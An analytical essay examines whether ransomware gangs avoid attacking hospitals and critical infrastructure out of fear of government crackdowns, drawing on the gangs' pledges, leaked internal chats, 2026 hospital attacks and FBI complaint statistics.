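After the FBI acted against BlackCat in December 2023, the gang lifted most of its target bans. This is the opposite of what people would expect from the popular lesson of Colonial Pipeline, that pressure makes gangs more restrained. Anger probably played some part, but a gang might also do this for business reasons.

Operators might accept losing income to a target ban if they think it keeps the police away. After a raid, they no longer have that reason to keep the ban. They also need to keep their affiliates from leaving, and can offer them a longer list of permitted victims as a reason to stay.

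The practical effect of the change is uncertain. The gang's affiliates had attacked the Tampa medical device company seven months before the FBI acted, so the old rules had not kept them out of healthcare. The looser rules also ended with the gang's exit scam in 2024.

A government's threat of punishment changes whom a gang attacks only if the gang expects to be safer when it avoids certain targets. Police weaken that expectation when they strike every large gang, whatever its targets. But sparing gangs that leave hospitals alone would mean tolerating their extortion of everyone else, which no democratic government could easily defend in public. A compromise is to pursue all gangs but put more effort into the worst attacks, which is roughly what the deputy attorney general promised after Colonial. This can work only if gangs notice that the worst attacks draw a stronger response.

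### The hospital attacks of late 2026

In the fall of 2026, several attacks did the kind of harm that should provoke a backlash. University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, disconnected its systems from the internet after staff noticed unusual activity on its servers (News 5 Cleveland, *University Hospitals confirms cybersecurity incident caused outage, some services still disrupted*, 2026). It rescheduled some appointments and elective procedures. Patients regained access to its online portal about two weeks later (Gray, *University Hospitals says MyChart now accessible after cybersecurity incident*, 2026). The hospital called this a cybersecurity incident, so it may not have been ransomware.

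On October 26, an attack hit the University of New Mexico's health system, which has the state's only children's hospital, burn unit and top-level trauma center. The health system turned ambulances away for about two hours and told staff to unplug their desktop computers. It also canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). A new gang called BYOD claimed the attack that evening, then apologized and offered free decryptors. BYOD said it had reached 36,000 systems. The hospital said the attack had hit only staff devices, not its core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). By Wednesday, all the hospital's facilities were working again, and it had paid nothing.

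The attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, in the French Caribbean, did more lasting damage. The hospital is the largest on an island of about 380,000 people. Its computers and telephones failed on the evening of Saturday, November 21. It suspended radiation therapy, canceled Monday's chemotherapy sessions and postponed some operations for the rest of the week. France's cybersecurity agency said the attack appeared to involve ransomware, although the hospital's managers said on Monday that they had received no ransom demand (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*).

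In New Mexico, the FBI began a forensic analysis. French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation but did not know who the attackers were. News reports from the weeks after the three attacks mention no arrests, seized servers or sanctions. BYOD was still active on November 1, when it added Michigan State University to its leak site. *Michigan State cyber incident claimed by ransomware gang behind recent hospital attack* (Greig, 2026) links that claim to suspicious activity the university had noticed in early October. BYOD may therefore not have attacked anyone new after New Mexico, but it was still operating openly.

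The measures that came out of Washington that month would protect hospitals rather than hurt gangs. The Senate passed a bill expanding the cybersecurity requirements for healthcare organizations. The White House announced Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot in which companies such as Microsoft and Cisco give rural hospitals free security services and backup devices (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). The announcement came on the same day as the New Mexico attack, so it cannot have been a response.

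The Senate bill followed a breach at Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that handles medical claims and payments. UnitedHealth's chief executive had testified to Congress about the attack by May 2024, more than two years before the Senate vote. According to Fortune (2024), he said Change had immediately disconnected from other systems to stop the attack from spreading. Hospitals often take their records and scheduling systems offline for the same reason, so part of the disruption comes from the victims' own precautions, as it did at Colonial.

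Defense is a sensible priority while patients are waiting. When ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026, the local FBI chief said the bureau's priority was helping to get the hospital's systems running again (Wise, 2026). But spending on defense at most makes attacks on hospitals less likely to succeed, and it gives gangs no reason to fear attempting them.

That fall, American authorities brought Khlynovskiy to Tennessee and helped with the arrests in Ukraine. They also removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers after linking it to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). No reported evidence links any of these actions to the attacks in Cleveland, New Mexico or Guadeloupe, and most of them must have been under way before those attacks.

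An arrest came soon after one embarrassing attack, in which a hacking group called ShinyHunters stole sensitive data on thousands of FBI agents. On October 8, the FBI arrested a Canadian in Pennsylvania on suspicion of helping the group. The suspect was visiting for a cyber insurance conference, according to *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (Krebs, 2026). The theft closed no emergency rooms, but police may respond faster to an attack on themselves than to one on patients. It also helped that the suspect had come to the United States.

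It is too early to say that the hospital attackers have escaped. Vasinskyi's arrest took three months and Lytvynenko's sentence took five years, so a few weeks of silence is little evidence that the attackers will avoid prison. It is stronger evidence that they did not provoke the swift, frightening reaction people associate with Colonial, which should have been visible by early November. BYOD was still adding names to its leak site at that point.

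### The attacks that drew no crackdown

The Colonial and REvil cases are famous partly because of what governments did afterwards, which creates a selection problem. If gangs disrupted 100 hospitals and governments went after the attackers in five of those cases, newspapers and books would mostly cover those five. A reader who knew only those cases would conclude that governments usually go after gangs that attack hospitals, while a gang member who knew about all 100 would put the risk at 5%.

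In 2026, an outage at Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri disrupted medical records, the transfer of scans and the routing of emergency patients. A gang called Wallstreet claimed responsibility, but the hospital did not confirm that ransomware was involved, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). The harm to anyone who needed the emergency room that day was as real as in Albuquerque, but cases at little-known hospitals like this one rarely enter arguments about what happens to gangs that go too far.

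The public record can also understate how much gangs were punished. General Nakasone acknowledged military action against ransomware groups without naming the operations, so a gang that seems to have escaped may have secretly lost servers or money. Such losses can hurt the gang but do little to warn others. Arrests years later also get much less attention than the original attack, and few people will connect a criminal sentence in Tennessee with disruption at Irish hospitals.

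Most of the cases here are famous, so they fall well short of a fair test of whether outrage leads to crackdowns. Such a test would list outages, rank them by harm before looking at any response, and follow each gang for several years. The cases do include serious attacks on hospitals after which nothing obvious happened to the gang for months. Outrage seems to raise the chance of a crackdown most when the harm is widespread, the victims are American and investigators already have a way into the gang's operation. The table compares the cases. Delays are measured from the attack where there was only one.

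| Gang and attack | Harm | Action against the gang | Fate of the brand | Fate of the people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DarkSide: Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Fuel shortages in the Southeast | Threats within days; part of the ransom seized after a month | Closed after six days; probably back as BlackMatter in late July | Operators apparently kept their money |
| Conti: Irish health service, May 2021 | Canceled care nationwide; four months to restore servers | Some domains seized after about four months | Carried on until 2022 | Many joined other gangs; one member sentenced in 2026 |
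| REvil: JBS (May 2021) and Kaseya (July 2021) | Beef plants stopped; up to 1,500 businesses hit | Servers hijacked about 16 weeks after Kaseya | Vanished in July, returned in September, taken down in October | Kaseya attacker sentenced to 13 years and seven months |
| BlackCat: many attacks, 2023 | Victims included a medical device company and a doctor's office | FBI operation in December 2023 | Lifted most target bans; exit scam in 2024 | Two affiliates sentenced to four years each |
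| LockBit: many attacks, 2019 to 2024 | Victims in finance, government and healthcare | Servers seized in February 2024; sanctions | Relaunched; revenue down almost 80% | At least seven earlier members stayed on |
| Unknown: University Hospitals, Cleveland, October 2026 | Procedures rescheduled; patient portal down for about two weeks | None reported in the first two weeks | No known brand | Unknown |
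| BYOD: University of New Mexico, October 2026 | Ambulances diverted; more than 30 clinics affected | FBI analysis; no seizure reported in the first week | Still naming victims six days later | Unknown |
| Unknown: Guadeloupe, November 2026 | Cancer treatment and surgery disrupted | French criminal investigation opened within days | No known brand | Unknown |

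## What the gangs say in public and in leaked messages

Governments cracked down on some gangs that attacked fuel supplies and hospitals but left others alone for months, so a gang planning its next attack could reasonably have expected either response. The avoidance claim, that gangs foresee a crackdown and pick their victims accordingly, depends on which they expected. Their own words are the most direct evidence, although much of what they publish is advertising. Outsiders have also obtained private messages from three large gangs, Conti, Black Basta and LockBit, whose members did not expect the public to read them.

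### Promises to spare hospitals

In March 2020, Abrams (2020) asked several gangs for the news site BleepingComputer whether they would keep attacking health organizations during the pandemic. DoppelPaymer, the first to answer, said that it always tried to avoid hospitals and nursing homes, and that when it attacked a local government it left 911 lines alone, apart from occasional accidents. It said it would give a free decryptor to any medical organization it hit by mistake. According to the security firm Binary Defense, the gang excluded drug companies from this offer because "they earn a lot of extra on panic".

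Maze promised to stop all activity against medical organizations until the situation with the virus had stabilized, but it would not confirm that it would unlock their files for free. *Ransomware attackers pledge to back off attacking medical entities during pandemic* (Dissent, 2020) reported that the gang had also just announced discounts for its victims, whom it called "partners". The trade publication SearchSecurity noticed that Maze's pledge did not mention local governments or public health agencies. Clop told BleepingComputer that it had never attacked hospitals, orphanages or nursing homes and never would. REvil did not reply, nor did Ryuk, whose members went on to run Conti.

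The gangs made these promises fourteen months before the Colonial Pipeline attack, so the backlash of 2021 cannot explain them. DoppelPaymer described sparing hospitals as an existing habit. Its operators may already have feared what would happen if a patient died, or just disliked the idea of causing a death.

The gangs also risked little by making these promises. A gang with no plans to attack a hospital gave up nothing by promising not to, and if it broke the promise, it could blame an affiliate. SearchSecurity doubted that the operators had much control over whom their affiliates attacked.

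### Why the forums stopped taking ransomware ads

On May 13, 2021, six days after Colonial shut its pipeline, the administrator of the crime forum XSS banned ransomware advertising, sales and negotiation services. The forum Exploit issued a similar ban a day later, and RAID followed within hours, according to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*. XSS and Exploit carried ads for the bigger gangs, while newer gangs used RAID to build a reputation.

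The XSS administrator explained, "There's too much publicity," in a post that Krebs on Security quoted. The administrator complained that people now associated ransomware with geopolitical tensions and government-backed hacking, and that the word had become "dangerous and toxic". In the quoted text, the administrator did not express regret about the people who could not buy gasoline.

The administrator's explanation is some of the best public evidence that criminals change their behavior to avoid attention. It is more believable than a promise made to a journalist because the administrator was turning away customers and writing for other criminals, who would not have been impressed by a show of conscience.

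But the forums were avoiding an association with ransomware, which is different from avoiding harm. They still let initial access brokers advertise entry to hacked networks, and The Record expected gangs to keep buying from those brokers in private. The ransomware forum that Babuk's leader opened that month soon took the name RAMP, and by November someone calling himself JordanConti was using it to recruit for Conti.

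The bans may have hurt small gangs more than large ones. REvil and Avaddon announced that they would stop advertising and work privately, which they could do because they already had plenty of affiliates. Two smaller gangs, Ako and Everest, didn't, and their leak sites went offline that weekend. The Record thought both had chosen to close.

Babuk urged other gangs to go private too, just after publishing the rest of the data it had stolen from the Washington, D.C., police department. According to Intel 471, the 250-gigabyte archive reportedly included officers' personal details and information about police informants. Babuk apparently thought a gang could leak such data and still stay out of trouble if it advertised more discreetly.

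DarkSide's experience suggests that discretion alone cannot keep a gang out of sight. The Record cited the security firm AdvIntel, which found that DarkSide had tried harder than any other ransomware gang to avoid attention. It failed because an affiliate attacked Colonial Pipeline.

### What the rules leave open

On May 14, 2021, the day Conti's ransomware shut down the Irish health service's computers, REvil and Avaddon released coordinated statements with new rules for their affiliates. The two gangs banned attacks on government, healthcare, educational and charitable organizations in every country. Affiliates now had to get the operators' approval before running the ransomware on any other victim.

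Neither gang's list of banned victims included pipelines. Colonial is a private fuel company, so an affiliate of either gang could still have attacked it with the operators' permission. DarkSide's list had been similar and had not prevented the attack on Colonial. If REvil and Avaddon were responding to the fuel shortage, it is odd that they promised to spare schools and charities but did not mention fuel.

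The approval requirement could have made up for this, since operators who reviewed every target could have rejected another attack like the one on Colonial. Sixteen days later, an attack with REvil's ransomware stopped the American plants of JBS, the world's largest meat company. Either REvil's operators approved the attack, or they were not enforcing their new rule. They might have approved it without expecting the plants to stop, but in that case their review still failed to screen out a highly disruptive attack.

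LockBit's more detailed rules let affiliates "very carefully and selectively" attack drug companies, dental clinics and plastic surgeons, according to teiss' *LockBit apologises for ransomware attack on SickKids, releases free decryptor*. Affiliates could not encrypt files at institutions where the damage might kill someone, such as cardiology centers and maternity hospitals. The ban also covered places that perform surgery with high-tech equipment, according to GBHackers' *Lockbit Ransomware Group Apologized For the Attack On Hospital for Sick Children*.

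However, LockBit's rules allowed affiliates to steal data from any medical institution, as Heimdal Security's *LockBit ransomware gives free decryptor to SickKids hospital* explains. An affiliate could copy every record in a maternity hospital and threaten to publish them without breaking the rules, as long as the hospital's computers kept working. Under double extortion, the threat to publish is worth money on its own, so LockBit's ban cost its affiliates less than it seems to.

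The distinction makes sense for a gang that fears a backlash. Locking a hospital's computers can force it to turn away ambulances within the hour, while stealing records usually hurts people later and less visibly. The distinction makes equal sense for a gang that doesn't want to kill anyone but has no objection to blackmail. We can't tell from the rule's wording which kind of gang LockBit was.

LockBit also forbade affiliates to encrypt companies that generate electricity or that produce and distribute petroleum. Unlike REvil's rule, this one would have covered Colonial, so it is more plausible as a lesson from the May 2021 attack. However, Sophos' *LockBit in action* calls these rules ostensible and describes how LockBit's operators handed control of negotiations and payments to their affiliates. That would make it hard for the operators to notice when a victim runs a power plant.

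The gang Kill Security has a looser rule: affiliates need special approval from an administrator to attack healthcare. Paubox (2026), a company that sells email security to healthcare organizations, says the gang is still highly active against them. If administrators usually approve these attacks, the rule offers little protection and may only let them choose hospitals to attack before affiliates do.

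The table sets out what each gang claimed its rule was.

| Gang | Off limits | Still allowed | Who decides | What happens after a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoppelPaymer, March 2020 | Hospitals, nursing homes, 911 lines | Drug companies | Not stated | Free decryptor for the victim |
| Maze, March 2020 | Medical organizations, until the virus situation stabilized | Local governments and public health agencies, which the pledge did not mention | Not stated | No promise of a free decryptor |
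| REvil and Avaddon, May 2021 | Government, healthcare, education, charities | Any other victim, with approval | Operators, before each attack | None reported |
| LockBit, by December 2022 | Encryption that could cause death | Theft of medical data; "selective" attacks on drug companies, dentists and plastic surgeons | Not stated | Expulsion and a free decryptor in one known case |
| Kill Security, reported in 2026 | Healthcare without approval | Healthcare with approval | An administrator | None reported |

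### The rule that protects Russia

The ban on attacking victims in Russia and its neighbors leaves much less room for interpretation. The security industry often says that gangs enforce it by expelling affiliates who break it, and a 2026 case gives some idea of how well documented this is.

Paubox reports that Nova, a ransomware-as-a-service program, expelled an affiliate for attacking Eriell Group, an oilfield services company with headquarters in Uzbekistan and an office in Moscow. Paubox took the story from The Register's *'Dumbass' criminal breaks the 'first rule of ransomware club'* (2026). According to The Register, Eriell contacted Nova to point out the mistake. Nova then formally apologized, offered free help with the recovery and promised not to leak anything. It claimed it had not encrypted any files.

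The evidence that Nova expelled an affiliate comes from Nova itself. Nobody outside the gang seems to know who the affiliate was, and a hacker banned under one username can apply again under another.

The gang was also slow to notice its mistake. ransomware.live's *Eriell* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks leak sites, shows that Nova listed the company as a victim on May 26, a week before the apology. Nova's description began with "ERIELL Group RU". Whoever published it either did not read it or did not consider that "RU" might mean Russia. Nova seems to have applied even this rule, which gangs have strong reasons to enforce, only after the victim complained.

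Nova treated Clinical Diagnostics, a Dutch medical lab, more harshly than an oil company with a Moscow office, which received an apology and free technical support. Nova encrypted the lab's systems, stole sensitive medical data and took a ransom in exchange for not publishing it. Takkenberg reports in *A New Phase in Ransomware?* that the gang then made a second demand.

LockBit's leaked panel is better evidence because it shows how the gang's administrator treated Russian victims in private chats. LockBit affiliates attacked at least two Russian victims, including the city administration of Chebarkul, during the four months the leak covers. Searchlight Cyber's *LockBit in its Own Words* (2025) describes the administrator joining one chat, expressing anger at the affiliate and sending the victim free decryptors. Castaño and colleagues found one user account labeled "ru target".

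The administrator told the victim that an infiltrator had carried out the attack. In one case, somebody had apparently hacked the affiliate's own account. The administrator wondered whether this was "a special FBI operation to destroy my reputation" or a trick by competitors. The decryptor did not work, and it is not publicly known whether the victim recovered its files.

LockBit had blamed a rival for an attack before. According to a report on Vulners, LockBit's spokesman, LockBitSupp, denied responsibility for an attack on AN-Security, a Russian security company, and accused "Signature", supposedly the owner of Clop's affiliate program, of staging it as revenge for a ban from the Exploit forum.

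The accusation might be false, but LockBitSupp evidently expected other criminals to find it plausible, which they would do only if they believed that attacking a Russian company in LockBit's name could seriously damage LockBit. It is hard to imagine one gang trying to ruin another by attacking a hospital in Ohio in its name. Gangs seem to fear the Russian authorities in a way they do not fear American ones.

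### What an apology costs

Gangs occasionally stop an attack on a hospital and hand over the decryptor. They present this as proof of their principles, but some cases are more convincing than others.

In September 2020, ransomware disabled Düsseldorf University Hospital in Germany. The attackers had addressed their ransom note to the affiliated university. When police told them they had hit a hospital, they withdrew their demand and supplied a decryption key. German authorities linked the ransomware to DoppelPaymer, a gang that had promised six months earlier to do this if it hit a hospital by mistake. A woman died after her ambulance had to go to another city, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her.

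The attackers in Düsseldorf gave up a possible ransom soon after the police contacted them, so this looks like a sincere correction, but their motive is less clear. They may have been horrified, or they may have realized that they could face a homicide investigation, which German prosecutors did open.

LockBit took much longer after an affiliate attacked Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) on December 18, 2022. It apologized on December 31, saying that the affiliate had violated its rules and "is no longer in our affiliate program". *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor* (2022) noted that the gang never explained the 13-day delay. By December 29, the hospital had restored half of its priority systems without LockBit's help.

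The free decryptor seems to have worked only on Linux and VMware systems, not Windows, according to HotHardware's *LockBit Ransomware Gang Issues Rare Apology For Attacking SickKids Hospital*. That may be because the affiliate had locked only those machines. IT World Canada's *Ransomware gang gives decryptor to Toronto’s SickKids Hospital* reported that the hospital's outside advisers were still assessing on January 1 whether to use the tool.

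Paubox argues that an affiliate who encrypts a children's hospital faces far less punishment than one who attacks a Russian company. This is slightly overstated, since LockBit announced the same penalty for the SickKids attack that Nova later announced for the Eriell attack. But LockBit took almost two weeks to announce it, and by then the attack was international news. The gang could have acted as soon as the affiliate reported a children's hospital as a victim, which suggests it cared more about the headlines than about the rule.

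BYOD's apology to the University of New Mexico in October 2026 is the strangest of the three. *Hacker Group Claims UNM Hospital Cyberattack, Then Apologizes and Offers Patients $2,500* (Torpey, 2026) printed the full message. "We have morals and we have a heart, we are not villains," the gang wrote. It offered free decryption keys for "the hospital sector only" and said it had not known it was locking machines that helped patients in real time. It said it would have kept the machines locked if they had held only appointments, patient information and research data, and that it would keep the data it had stolen.

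In its full message, BYOD invited affected patients to send proof and promised to pay them "up to $2500 each for the inconvenience". To collect, a patient would have had to send personal information to the people who had just stolen it, and the university warned patients about false offers of compensation. Greig reported the opposite, that the gang wanted $2,500 from people who wished to have their data destroyed.

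The excuse is only partly believable. In its first post, BYOD had boasted of compromising the hospital along with the main campus, and had listed rosters of electronic health records among the stolen data. The gang therefore knew that it had attacked a hospital, whatever it knew about individual machines. The keys were probably of little use by the time BYOD offered them on Tuesday, the day after the attack. That afternoon the hospital announced that its critical systems were working again, and it is unclear whether anyone used the keys.

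BYOD was about a month old and had listed six victims, including T-Mobile. It described its attacks as a kind of security testing that holds companies responsible for handling data carelessly. A gang that describes itself this way has an obvious reason to apologize when ambulances are diverted, because otherwise its description isn't credible. Greig reported that five days after apologizing, BYOD claimed to have data on 1.3 million current and former Michigan State University students.

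None of these attackers avoided hitting a hospital. At most, they realized late that they had hit one and limited the damage, and by the time LockBit and BYOD did so, the hospitals were already recovering. Their apologies suggest that gangs do not want a reputation for killing patients, perhaps because they fear the FBI, because future victims might refuse to deal with them, or because their members have relatives who go to hospitals.

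### What Conti's members wrote to each other

The Conti leak is the richest source on how a large gang talked about its victims. It includes messages from 463 usernames over about 20 months, spanning the Colonial attack and Conti's attack on Ireland's health service.

On October 26, 2020, a Conti manager called Target proposed attacking clinics across the United States that week. "There will be panic. 428 hospitals," Target wrote. The journalist Brian Krebs published the message in March 2022, and a reader quoted it in a comment on *A Detailed Look at the Conti Ransomware Gang* (Schneier, 2022). Target plainly saw the panic as part of the appeal and was not worried that attacks on hospitals would attract attention.

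The message came about a month after the attempt to take down Conti's TrickBot servers. Target, a Conti manager, may have wanted revenge or thought that frightened hospitals would pay quickly. Either way, pressure on the gang had not made Target more careful about hospitals.

The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned hospitals about the threat. The same reader thought the health sector was not hit harder than usual that week, which could mean the warning worked, the gang dropped the plan, or Target had been exaggerating.

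In a contrasting exchange, the developer reshaev reminded a colleague called pin of Conti's healthcare ban. Pin argued that the sports treatment center did not count because it had no resuscitation unit and was insured. According to Gray and colleagues, reshaev advised pin, who may have been an affiliate, to avoid such places from then on.

This is good evidence that the ban was more than publicity, because reshaev had no outside audience to impress. Pin's defense mentioned the resuscitation unit, which suggests that pin understood the rule much as LockBit later wrote it, as a ban on attacks that might kill someone. But as the exchange is described, reshaev neither gave a reason for the policy nor threatened to expel pin. Gray and colleagues presume that Conti broke the policy in Ireland for the money.

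Other messages make it harder to believe that fear of governments shaped Conti's choice of victims. In one, a member called poll mentioned a team that only "locks defense/military companies". Conti apparently dedicated a team to arms manufacturers, which should have been among the first targets it ruled out if it was trying to avoid angering powerful states.

Conti's recruiting did not become noticeably more timid after Colonial. In November 2021, after a security firm exposed details of the gang's servers, JordanConti announced on RAMP that Conti was undeterred and looking for staff. The advertisement asked for people who controlled large numbers of hacked corporate computers, "especially in the US", and for email scammers whose priority would be the United States. The boast about being undeterred is weak evidence, but the job description is stronger because Conti needed it to find suitable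 recruits. It shows that the gang was still hiring people to break into American companies six months after an American president had threatened ransomware gangs.

Gray and colleagues note that the periods missing from the leaked Conti logs match times when law enforcement disrupted the gang, which is when members would have had the most to say about the police. One manager also kept asking colleagues to move to other channels, so some sensitive conversations probably took place elsewhere. We can't conclude that Conti's members rarely worried about a crackdown just because they rarely wrote about it on this server.

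In August 2022, the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about five members of Conti. They included Target, who had wanted to attack 428 hospitals, and reshaev, who had told a colleague to leave healthcare alone. Reshaev built the ransomware and certainly belonged on the list, but gang members reading it would have seen no sign that restraint toward hospitals earns any credit.

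### Black Basta after the Ascension attack

The clearest private evidence that criminals expect a backlash comes from the leaked messages of Black Basta, the gang that many of Conti's members joined. In May 2024, its ransomware hit Ascension, a chain of about 140 hospitals in the United States. Some of the hospitals diverted ambulances, and staff returned to paper records. In February 2025, someone leaked roughly 200,000 of the gang's internal messages, which cover about a year, including the days after the attack.

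In these messages, members worried that American agencies would now have to go after them, and that they would be in much worse trouble if a patient died. They discussed giving Ascension the decryptor for free. These were private remarks by people deciding what to do with a valuable victim, so they are much stronger evidence of fear than anything LockBit or BYOD published.

The leaked messages support the first half of the avoidance claim, that gangs foresee a harsh response to visible harm. They give less support to the second half, that gangs change whom they attack. The gang had already locked the hospitals' computers by the time anyone brought up the FBI. Members also talked about a free decryptor, but that is easier than sending one. Some of them had been in Conti when it attacked Ireland's hospitals, so they could already foresee what an attack on Ascension might do.

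The leak may understate the gang's restraint, because it would hardly ever capture a decision to avoid a target. If a member had looked at a hospital chain in March, thought about the FBI and moved on to a furniture company, there might be no message about it. Every leak has this limitation. Still, a gang with a settled fear of attacking hospitals should not have needed this conversation in May.

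### What LockBit's panel shows about pressure

The LockBit leak of May 2025 is much narrower than the other two. It comes from the panel for LockBit "Lite", the $777 program for new affiliates. For its regular program, LockBit asked for a one-bitcoin deposit and checked applicants' reputations and past work. Searchlight Cyber therefore treats the leak as a snapshot of the gang's beginners.

The LockBit messages are also a different kind of evidence, because most are negotiations in which an affiliate is trying to get money out of a stranger, whereas Conti's members were writing to each other. The database has 208 of these chats, and in many of them the victim never replied. An affiliate who feared the FBI would be unlikely to tell a victim.

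The chats reveal more about money. Castaño and colleagues found affiliates quoting victims' insurance policies and bank balances to them to show that the victims could pay. Affiliates also attacked a relatively large number of Chinese organizations. Searchlight Cyber suggests that Chinese victims may attract less attention from the police, but one affiliate wrote, "We love working with China, they pay well."

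In another chat, a victim could not tell who was extorting it. An affiliate had attacked it while working with another gang, RansomHub, then moved to LockBit and brought the stolen data along. An affiliate blocked by one gang's target ban could presumably take a victim's data to another gang in the same way.

The panel contains one clear case of government pressure changing what an affiliate did. To get around the sanctions against LockBit, an affiliate called BaleyBeach told a victim to buy bitcoin for its "own needs", avoid mentioning LockBit and send the money to a wallet with no link to any gang. "Technically you don't pay LockBit, you pay to independent researchers," BaleyBeach explained.

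## What the victim counts show

Victim counts should be better evidence of whether ransomware gangs avoid critical infrastructure than what the gangs say, because a gang can be afraid of the FBI and still attack hospitals. If gangs did become more restrained after the Colonial Pipeline backlash, critical infrastructure should have made up a smaller share of victims after May 2021 than before, and the share should have fallen most among gangs that banned such attacks.

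Nobody has a full list of victims. Researchers count names on leak sites, the FBI counts complaints, and blockchain analysts count payments. Each method misses many attacks, and some kinds of victims are more likely to be left out than others.

### Promises and healthcare victims

Bernhard Schneider, an analyst at the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva nonprofit, compared what gangs had said about healthcare with whom they had attacked. The institute's *Big Statements Matter Little for Victims* reports that at least 39 gangs attacked healthcare organizations in 27 countries over about 18 months from May 2020. Twelve of the gangs had promised not to, and at least six of those 12 had attacked hospitals.

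The other six may have kept their promises as they understood them. Most of the 12 considered drug companies legitimate targets because the companies supposedly benefited from the pandemic, and some had promised only to spare hospitals. Three gangs also said that they might hit a hospital by mistake and would then provide a free decryptor.

Allan Liska of Recorded Future told SC Media that gangs' claims to spare a sector are "completely worthless". LockBit's record supports this view. The gang claimed to forbid attacks on healthcare, yet its leak site had documents from the second-most healthcare victims of any gang in the study.

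But the study counted only gangs that had attacked healthcare, so it could not have found one that kept a promise to leave healthcare alone. If another 12 gangs had made that promise and kept it, gangs would have kept half of all the promises, and the study's numbers would be the same.

Any large gang will probably hit a clinic eventually, so healthcare's share of its victims is more informative than whether it has ever attacked one. Bell calculated these shares for 2025 from leak sites in *Ransomware in Healthcare* (2026). The table lists them beside the CyberPeace Institute's figures.

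| Gang | Period | Healthcare share of victims | What the gang had said about healthcare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groove | By late 2021 | 37.5% (3 of 8) | An apparent associate asked for access to hospitals |
| FIN12, hackers linked to Ryuk | By late 2021 | 20% | No promise reported |
| Hive | By late 2021 | 12% | No promise reported |
| Pysa | By late 2021 | 9% | No promise reported |
| Conti | By late 2021 | 4% | Private rule against attacking it |
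| Six active gangs that made no statement | By late 2021 | 12% on average | Nothing |
| INC | 2025 | Over 18% | No promise reported |
| Qilin | 2025 | Just over 10% | Declared in 2024 that it would attack medical institutions |
| Akira and Clop together | 2025 | About 3% | Clop promised in 2020 to spare hospitals |

Conti and Clop, which had a rule or a promise, are among the gangs with the lowest healthcare shares, which mildly supports the idea that such rules matter. However, Bell points out that Clop broke in through software flaws that mostly affected industries such as manufacturing, so it may have attacked few hospitals without trying to avoid them. Open threats are also a poor guide, since INC's healthcare share was much higher than that of Qilin, which had announced that it would attack medical institutions.

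Groove's share comes from only eight victims. If 12% of a gang's potential victims were in healthcare and it ignored sector when choosing targets, three or more of its first eight victims would be in healthcare about 6% of the time. Among dozens of gangs, a couple could seem to specialize in healthcare by chance.

### The dip after Colonial

The CyberPeace Institute's data cover 18 months, from a year before the Colonial attack to about six months after it, so its shares can't show whether anything changed that May. CrowdStrike tracked ransomware attacks on large organizations more closely in the weeks around the shutdown. The attacks CrowdStrike observed had reached their highest level of the year by May 7, 2021, the day Colonial shut its pipeline. Publicly visible attacks and the number of leaks that gangs posted both fell in early June. Attacks then continued at about the level of the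 first three months of the year.

The drop therefore took activity back to roughly where it had been that winter. CrowdStrike gave no counts, so the size of the drop is hard to judge. Activity that has just reached a yearly high is likely to fall somewhat anyway. Several gangs had closed by the end of June, and their affiliates may have needed a few weeks to find another operator.

Attackers may also have been hiding. CrowdStrike thought the fall in leak-site posts probably meant that some gangs had changed their methods to be harder to track. A gang can extort a victim without naming it publicly, by privately sending it samples of the stolen files and threatening to publish the rest. In June 2021, each new post risked attracting the attention of governments that had just promised to act against ransomware. Gangs therefore had reason to post fewer victims even if they attacked as many companies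 as before, and researchers counting posts would have recorded a decline.

Even if the decline was entirely real, it would be weak evidence for the avoidance claim. CrowdStrike described large victims in general and did not report whether gangs had moved from pipelines and hospitals to law firms. A gang that paused its attacks in June would have lowered the count without changing its choice of targets.

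### What victims reported to the FBI

The FBI's complaint center sorts ransomware victims by sector, and its count can include victims whether or not they paid. The table shows how many complaints the center received each year, next to estimates of total ransom payments.

| Year | All ransomware complaints | From critical infrastructure | From healthcare | Ransom payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
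| 2021 | 3,729 | 649 (tracking began in June) | 148 (tracking began in June) | $712 million (blockchain) |
| 2022 | 2,385 | 870 | 210 | About $620 million (bank reports) |
| 2023 | 2,825 | 1,193 | – | $1.1 billion (bank reports) |
| 2024 | 3,156 | About 1,300 | 238 | $892 million (blockchain); $734 million (bank reports) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | About 2,120 | 460 | $820 million (blockchain) |

Most of the complaint figures come from the FBI's *2021 Internet Crime Report*, *2022 Internet Crime Report*, *2023 Internet Crime Report* (2024) and *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The 2025 infrastructure figure is the sum of the FBI's counts for each sector. The American Hospital Association (2025) reported the healthcare figure for 2024.

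The infrastructure figure for 2024 is an estimate. In *Complaints about ransomware attacks on US infrastructure rise 9%, FBI says*, Vicens reports a 9% increase over 2023, which implies about 1,300 complaints. But Vicens also says infrastructure accounted for almost half of all ransomware complaints in 2024, which would be closer to 1,500.

The FBI began sorting ransomware complaints by sector in June 2021, a month after the Colonial attack, so its figures cannot show what changed that May. Total complaints fell by 36% from 2021 to 2022, while complaints from critical infrastructure rose from 649 to 870. The 2021 critical infrastructure figure probably covers only seven months. If so, the full-year equivalent is about 1,110, and these complaints fell by 22% in 2022. Either way, critical infrastructure made up a larger share of complaints in 2022 than in 2021, which is the opposite of what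 the avoidance claim predicts.

The share kept rising, from 36% in 2022 to 42% in 2023 and 59% in 2025. Some of the latest jump may come from changes in how the FBI sorts complaints or who files them, because complaints from outside critical infrastructure seem to have fallen in 2025 while the total rose by 14%. But Bell's leak-site data also suggest that attacks on healthcare increased, with gangs posting 74% more hospitals and 67% more clinics in 2025 than in 2024.

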